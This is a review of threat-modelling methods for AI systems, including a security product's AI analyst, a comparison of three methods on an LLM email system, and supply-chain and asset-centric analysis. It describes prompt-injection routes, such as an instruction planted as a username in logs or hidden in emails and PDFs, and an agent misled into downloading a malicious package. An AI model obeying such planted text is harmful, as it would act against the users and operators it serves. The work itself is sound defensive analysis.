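|---|---|---|
| Dashboard and gateway | Weak login checks, hijacked sessions, misuse of the programming interface | Prevent unauthorised access, protect confidentiality |
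| Central manager | Altered logs, unreliable evidence, detection rules compromised by a supplier | Protect the integrity of data, handle vulnerabilities |
| AI analyst | Unsafe actions, gradual changes in the model's behaviour, misuse of high privileges, prompt manipulation | Minimise negative impact, meet the manufacturer's general duties |
| Programs on customers' computers | Stolen credentials, attacks that spread through the response channel, replayed commands | Limit the attack surface, reduce the impact of incidents |

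The team used STRIDE for the dashboard, gateway and manager, an OWASP list for the web interface, and MITRE's ATT&CK for the programs on customers' computers. They found that none of these covered the threats specific to the AI analyst, so they took those from a catalogue of AI security controls. This is a quick way to start, but it reverses the usual order of identifying threats and then choosing controls. A team that derives threats from a list of controls will tend to find the threats that already have a control.

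The legal duty that the team's table links to the AI analyst also fits poorly. The Act's duty to minimise negative impact concerns the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. It covers a model that wrongly disconnects a server, but not one that deletes evidence or reveals a password. The duties on integrity and confidentiality would cover those failures, but the table links these duties only to other components.

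Koutidis and colleagues call the choice of product boundary the most consequential decision, because every later document depends on it. They included the manager, the AI component and the programs on customers' computers, but left out the customers' operating systems and the sources of the logs. This boundary is reasonable for assigning legal responsibility, but an attacker can often influence what a log contains. For example, an attacker could enter an instruction to the model as a username, and the failed login would put that text in the log. If the alert included it, the instruction would reach a model that can choose commands for customers' computers.

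The product has some protection against this. The programs on customers' computers run only commands on a permitted list, and fixed rules take over when the model proposes something outside its approved responses. An attacker could still try to trigger a permitted action at the wrong time, for example to disconnect a healthy computer. The team's evidence for this component includes records of human approval, a test of the AI's off switch, and a plan for reversing the AI's actions.

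The team recorded 30 risks, 12 of them critical and 14 high, and matched them with 65 controls. Only four risks concerned AI and autonomous operation, but these needed 14 controls, as many as any other area. Most of the gaps were in documentation, such as a control that existed without an approved policy. In a rehearsal with an invented vulnerability, the team drafted its report well within the 24-hour limit for an early warning. It also found that only one person had an account on the reporting portal and that nobody had written down who gave legal approval.

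These results come from one company assessing its own product on a compliance platform it helped develop. No outside auditor checked them, and the work addressed 27 of the 42 objectives the platform lists for the Act. The finding about documentation is plausible, but it is also what a tool for organising documents would be most likely to reveal.

If a bank bought SEUXDR, it would have to manage both the product and its supplier under DORA. The bank would be responsible for the log sources and operating systems that Clone Systems left out. It would therefore need to draw how data flows from its logs to the model and on to the commands, including the part inside the product. It would also need to ask Clone Systems which commands the model can trigger without a person's approval.

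## Three methods tried on one company's email system

Clone Systems combined several lists. A firm that wants to adopt a single method instead has little evidence to help it choose, because designers usually test their own methods. In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues published a comparison of three methods applied to a system from a small or medium-sized company.

The system reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. A language model, rented through Microsoft's Azure cloud, reads attached PDF files, processes the emails, prepares customers' records and writes the reports. Other parts of the system register customers and display dashboards. The diagram of the system has 2 outside parties, 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows, so STRIDE per element would give at least 166 candidate threats. The researchers examined only the processes that use the language model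 and their data flows. They counted three such processes in the diagram but analysed four.

| Method | What the analyst draws | Where the threats come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-service framework | A data flow diagram | STRIDE threats for four groups of assets: data, model, environment and process |
| ADMIn | The steps by which developers build the software | A list of attacks on the dataset, the model and its inputs |
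| ThreatFinderAI | A data flow diagram with extra symbols for AI assets, such as prompts | Public catalogues, which the software searches for each asset |

*ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) provides a standard diagram of AI development, from collecting data to running the finished model. The analyst deletes the steps that the developers didn't use, adds any that are missing, and attaches attacks to the resulting steps. Kumar and colleagues tried this on an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photos, and on a program that detects potholes. Neither takes text prompts, so prompt injection didn't apply. The email system was therefore a new kind of test for ADMIn. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues attached ADMIn's attacks to a data flow diagram.

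### What each method found

The researchers compared the results with the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. The table shows where each method found a threat in each category.

| OWASP category | AI-as-a-service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | All four processes | All four processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | All four processes | Three outgoing flows | All four processes, three outgoing flows |
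| Data and model poisoning | All four processes, five incoming flows | All four processes, five incoming flows | Five incoming flows, three outgoing flows |
| Unbounded consumption | PDF processing, report writing | PDF processing, report writing | PDF processing, report writing |
| Supply chain weaknesses | – | – | – |
| Improper output handling | – | – | – |
| Excessive agency | – | – | – |
| System prompt leakage | – | – | – |
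| Misinformation | – | – | – |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

None of the three methods found anything in five of the nine categories that apply. Excessive agency is a serious omission, since OWASP moved it from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026. In this system, it could mean that the process checking emails for duplicates also has permission to delete customer records. Misinformation could be an invented figure in a market report that a customer relies on.

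The AI-as-a-service framework may deserve more credit for covering prompt injection than Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues gave it. Its list includes evasion, which they describe as manipulating outside inputs to change the model's behaviour or bypass its intended logic. A malicious instruction in an email fits that description well. They sensibly left a category blank unless the match was clear, but they applied this rule unevenly. The framework doesn't explicitly list data poisoning either, yet they credited the framework with covering it because an analyst could record such an attack as tampering.

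Because the company rents its model, this "poisoning" is mostly false or malicious data entering the workflow, for example in an attachment, rather than corruption of training data. The same email could count as poisoning in one row of the table and prompt injection in another.

Because the OWASP list is the answer key, a method also gets no credit for finding a threat that the list omits. ThreatFinderAI had an advantage, because one of its catalogues, the AI Exchange, also comes from OWASP. False alarms don't count against a method, so one that attached every threat to every element would get a perfect score. Some of the gaps may be due to the scope, since the analysis didn't cover the dashboards and most of the data stores.

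### What seven developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team rated the methods on a six-point scale for seven qualities, including whether each method found important threats and how much effort it would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. Each method scored lowest on finding threats that arise from how people work with the system, which matches the gap for excessive agency.

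The developers had not used any of the methods. They read a report that described each one, its results and its coverage of the OWASP list, so their ratings are partly a reaction to the researchers' findings. They rated the AI-as-a-service framework above ADMIn for finding important threats, even though the framework had no entry for prompt injection, which they named among the most valuable threats in the report. One called it "a real eye-opener". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn was rated lower because the attacks on models that it lists matter little to a company that rents its model, and because its descriptions are less detailed.

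The written answers are more useful than the scores. The developers wanted checklists, a short training session and a link to the system where they already track their work. One said that without help, the team would not have noticed the risk of leaks through cloud services. This suggests that even an incomplete method is worth using in a company with no security specialists.

### How ThreatFinderAI works

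*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the seven steps of ThreatFinderAI at a legal advice company. The company writes many similar objection letters and wanted a language model to draft them from customers' details and case files.

1. The team chose customer data as the key asset and confidentiality as the property to protect. An adviser would check every letter, so errors mattered less, and staff could still write letters by hand if the system failed.
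2. A specialist in cloud systems drew the design. The tool provides 72 symbols for AI assets, each with a label that software can read.
3. The software extracted ten assets from the drawing, four of them relevant to confidentiality.
4. It looked up the assets in a catalogue and returned six threats to customer data. The user can choose between the OWASP AI Exchange, ATLAS and a catalogue from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
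5. The specialist removed threats that arise while someone develops a model, because the company would not use customer data for training. Three remained: a leak through the prompt, sensitive text in the output, and theft from the existing customer database.
6. The tool suggested controls for the two new threats, including removing personal details before they reach the model and having a person review each letter.
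7. The team estimated in money the risk that would remain with these controls in place.

An analyst could miss a supply-chain threat at the fifth step. Ignoring development was reasonable when the question was how customer data might leak, but a company that applied the same filter to the model itself would hide anything that went wrong while the supplier trained it. Von der Assen and colleagues advise analysts to draw how a ready-made model's training data were collected, even when the supplier does the collecting, but the filter can hide that part of the drawing with one click.

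### Putting a price on the remaining risk

For each kind of loss, the experts give a lowest and highest cost per event, a lowest and highest number of events, and how confident they are in these ranges. The total loss over a period is

*L* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*_N

where *N* is the number of events and each *X* is the cost of one event. The tool draws *N* from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events occur at a given average rate. It draws each cost from a log-normal distribution, in which most losses are moderate and a few are very large. It repeats this 100,000 times and reports the totals at three points: 20% of the way up the range of simulated results, halfway, and 80%. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, a calculation that uses many random trials.

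The experts made these estimates for the legal advice company, in Swiss francs:

| Loss | Events in ten years | Cost per event | Confidence | Optimistic total | Middle total | Pessimistic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fine | 0–2 | 10,000–100,000 | 90% | 69,162 | 139,647 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0–5 | 100,000–500,000 | 90% | 1,177,150 | 1,822,151 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal dispute over copyright | 0–1 | 200,000–300,000 | 95% | 0 | 292,027 | 582,141 |

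These totals don't follow from the estimates. Two fines of 100,000 francs would cost 200,000, but the pessimistic total, which one simulated period in five is supposed to reach or exceed, is higher. The other two rows have the same problem. The error is clearest for the legal dispute. If the experts are 95% sure that there will be at most one dispute, a Poisson distribution gives no dispute in about 70% of periods or more, so the middle total should be zero.

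Taken at face value, the ranges imply average losses over ten years of roughly 45,000 francs for fines, 790,000 for lost customers and 90,000 for disputes. Von der Assen and colleagues also call their totals annualised, although the event counts cover ten years. A company that used the published figures to decide how much money to set aside could be wrong by a large factor.

The correction does not change the ranking of the three losses, which was the more useful result. Lost customers are by far the largest risk, so the researchers suggest letting customers choose between a cheaper service that uses the model and a more expensive one in which an expert does everything. STRIDE or CVSS would not have led to that idea, because it changes the contract rather than the software.

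Huwyler recommends the same kind of simulation, with each control modelled as reducing how often a loss occurs or how much it costs. A firm could then compare the price of a control with the loss it prevents, which the healthcare study's cost levels did not allow. He suggests setting reserves high enough to cover losses in 19 cases out of 20. The upper end of the loss distribution depends most heavily on the experts' guesses about rare events. Public records offer little help, because a count of reported incidents can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many firms were exposed.

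### ThreatFinderAI with seven users

Von der Assen and colleagues also tested whether people could find threats with the tool. Four experts first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it, and listed 44 threats. Seven other people then received the platform's architecture, a written description and a video tutorial. Two had master's degrees in data science, three had bachelor's degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one a lawyer. They placed the tool's symbols on the existing diagram and chose which security properties mattered, and the software then listed the threats.

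The 2024 paper concludes that the participants effectively identified all potential threats. But *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023), the thesis behind the experiment, reports that only four of the seven found all 44 threats: both data scientists, one software graduate and the pharmacist. Their lists had 901, 1,668, 296 and 1,232 entries.

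Many entries were repeats, because the tool's database holds only 96 different threats. Someone still has to read the list, and even the shortest list has more than six entries for every threat the experts considered relevant. That list came from the software graduate. According to Sharif, the graduate had worked in IT security, but the paper reports that no participant indicated cybersecurity knowledge.

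Sharif also explains that where participants put the symbols made no difference, because the software looked up each symbol's category and returned every threat in it. Anyone who placed one symbol from each of the six categories and applied no filter would have seen the whole database, including all 44 expert threats, though the participants didn't know this. The arrows and trust boundaries, which matter so much in the bank and Copilot cases, had no effect on the result. The test therefore shows that the database contains the threats the experts found, but it is weak evidence that drawing the system helped anyone find those threats.

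Participants gave the tool an average of 62 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, a grade of D, with individual scores from 45 to 85. The developers at the email company rated ThreatFinderAI best for effort, but they did not have to sort through hundreds of entries.

### How well STRIDE and its diagrams work

All three methods build on older techniques that researchers have tested more carefully, mostly with students. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years as they applied STRIDE to a medium-sized system that newspapers use to publish digital editions. The students had about 50 pages of documentation. The system had no security controls in the first two years, but in the third it already had controls on logins and permissions. The researchers concluded that STRIDE is fairly easy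 to learn but takes a lot of time, and that analysts overlook many threats.

Experienced analysts would probably miss fewer threats. But the email company's developers had no such experience, so the students may be a reasonable stand-in for them. The result also means that a blank in the comparison's table could be there either because the method doesn't cover the threat or because the person applying the method missed it.

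Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, studied the later task of checking a finished list of threats. They gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with invented ones. Adding a data flow diagram to a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which components exchange messages, did not significantly improve the students' ability to tell real threats from invented ones. The students still thought the data flow diagram was useful. People's opinion of a diagram is therefore a poor measure of how much it helps, which is another reason to be careful with the developers' ratings.

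An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. In *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024) asked 24 participants questions about an application's security. Participants' answers were 41% more correct when they had a data flow diagram whose elements were linked to the source code. Those who reported using the links also gave much better evidence for their answers.

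These two findings are compatible because the tasks differed and the second diagram came with a map to the code. A diagram seems to help most when it leads the analyst to something they can inspect. An ordinary data flow diagram often can't do this because it has so few kinds of element. Sion, Yskout and colleagues argue in *Security Threat Modeling* that this simplicity makes the diagrams easy to adopt but has significant drawbacks.

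### A malicious library

Most software includes libraries, which are packages of ready-made code that developers download from public registries. If an attacker gets a malicious package into a program, the package's code runs with the program's permissions. Only 7 of the 133 incidents in Huwyler's sample concerned the supply chain, while 81 concerned misuse.

An attacker can get in through dependency confusion. Suppose a company keeps an internal package in a private registry. The attacker learns the package's name and publishes a malicious package under the same name in a public registry. If the company's build software looks in the public registry, it downloads the attacker's version.

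If this happened to a package that the email system uses to read PDF files, the malicious code could copy every attachment, or alter the text or add instructions to it before it reached the language model. Nothing unusual would cross the boundary between the customer and the company.

None of the three methods' diagrams would be likely to show the attack:

- **The AI-as-a-service framework** would show PDF processing as one circle. Tampering with that process is on the list, but nothing in the drawing suggests that part of the process came from a registry.
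- **ADMIn** comes closest in principle, because its original drawing covers development, which is when the package arrives. But the drawing follows data and models and has no place for packages unless the analyst adds one. One of its attacks, corrupting the software's logic or code, would fit the result.
- **ThreatFinderAI** has a symbol for a ready-made model, so it is better placed to catch a malicious model than a malicious PDF reader. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found no explicit elements for third-party machine-learning libraries or container images (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run) in any of the three methods.

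The drawing is easy to fix once someone thinks of it. The analyst adds the public registry as an outside party, the build software as a process, and flows from the registry to the build and from the build to PDF processing. Plain STRIDE then gives 14 more candidate threats. One is spoofing of the registry's package, which closely resembles dependency confusion.

Analysts often don't think of supply-chain threats because they already trust the supplier. In ADMIn's pothole case, the developers dismissed the threat of someone intercepting data because they trusted their cloud provider's security. In the plant and animal case, Kumar and colleagues did record that an attacker could compromise the respected public source of the photos, but they classed this supply-chain threat as data poisoning.

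### Starting from the assets

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), by three researchers at Intel, proposes a method that makes trust in suppliers part of the analysis. Analysts usually take a known attack and ask whether it would work on the product. The researchers object that each new attack then requires a new analysis, and that the analyst often can't see the supplier's systems where some of the attack's steps would occur. In their method, the analyst first records what an attacker could do to each asset, and software then compares this record with the requirements of many attacks.

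The method uses eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters, the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, and the results of those tests. For each asset, the analyst chooses from nine capabilities.

| Kind | Capabilities, from stronger to weaker |
|---|---|
| Reading | Inspect all of it, inspect part of it, infer its properties, observe when the system uses it |
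| Writing | Change anything, make limited changes, influence it indirectly, contribute new data without seeing the rest |
| Blocking | Withhold it |

"Contribute" is the most useful addition. In an ordinary analysis, the analyst checks whether an attacker can read or change a file. A customer who sends an email can't read or change the model's full prompt, but can add text to it, which is enough for prompt injection. The bank's fraudster can likewise add to the training data but not read or change it.

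Control over a part usually gives weaker control over the whole, so an attacker who can rewrite one tool's description can only contribute to the prompt that contains it. Capabilities also pass from one asset to the next. Someone who can change the training data can influence the model, and through it the output. An analyst can therefore trace a weakness in one component to the attacks it makes possible.

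A backdoor attack, for example, requires an attacker who can contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the finished model's inputs to insert the trigger. If the record contains both capabilities, or stronger ones, the attack is in scope. If a new attack method appears, the analyst adds its requirements and compares them with the existing record.

For anything the company takes from others, the analyst records which capabilities an attacker may already have had over it, and the reasons for that assumption. Acceptable reasons include records of the asset's origin, the supplier's reputation and wide use by others. This improves on the three methods in the comparison, which have no step for such assumptions. At the email company, someone would have to write down why they trust the rented model.

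The PDF package is harder to identify because a library isn't one of the eight asset types, although Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention software libraries among the things that companies take from others. It enters the analysis only if someone recognises it as a route to an asset. The package can change the extracted text, which is part of the model's input, and can read every attachment. A single entry for it in the record would lead the analyst to prompt injection, disclosure and denial of service.

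In their own example, an agent writes programs in Rust, and an attacker's prompt tells it to use one of the company's internal packages. The agent adds the package's name to the project without specifying the private registry, so the build software downloads the attacker's public version. They can describe this attack, but to do so they add assets outside the eight types, such as the execution environment and the project's code.

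They also list write access to the file of dependencies as a requirement. But the attacker in the example never has write access, because the agent edits the file. The method's rule is to record the weakest capability that is enough, so the requirement should be "influence". Software comparing the record with the published requirement would find that the attacker can't write to the file and wrongly mark the attack as out of scope.

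The comparison is also cruder than the healthcare assistant's attack trees. It checks that some capability satisfies each requirement, but not that one attacker could have all the capabilities or obtain them in the right order. This makes it more cautious, but it also produces more false alarms.

Reputation is the weakest of the accepted reasons for trust. An attacker who takes over a popular package inherits its reputation, and the package's wide use increases the damage. For the Rust agent, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend stronger controls: always specifying the private registry, checking each package against a known fingerprint, and requiring a person to approve changes to the list of packages. The first two would stop dependency confusion, but not a malicious release from the package's real maintainer if the company accepted the update and recorded the new fingerprint.

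The proposal only partly fills the gap. It gives analysts a place to record supply-chain assumptions and a way to trace their consequences, but they still have to know which components their system contains. The evidence so far comes from two systems, the Rust agent and a document-search system, which the method's designers analysed themselves, so it isn't known whether other analysts would find more threats with it.

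Software can already generate data flow diagrams from source code. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose filling in the missing inventory by extending this software to the files that list a program's packages, models and container images. The diagram would then include the PDF package even if nobody remembered to add it. It would also be linked to the code, like the diagram that helped participants in the 2024 experiment, but it would still not show what a rented model contains.
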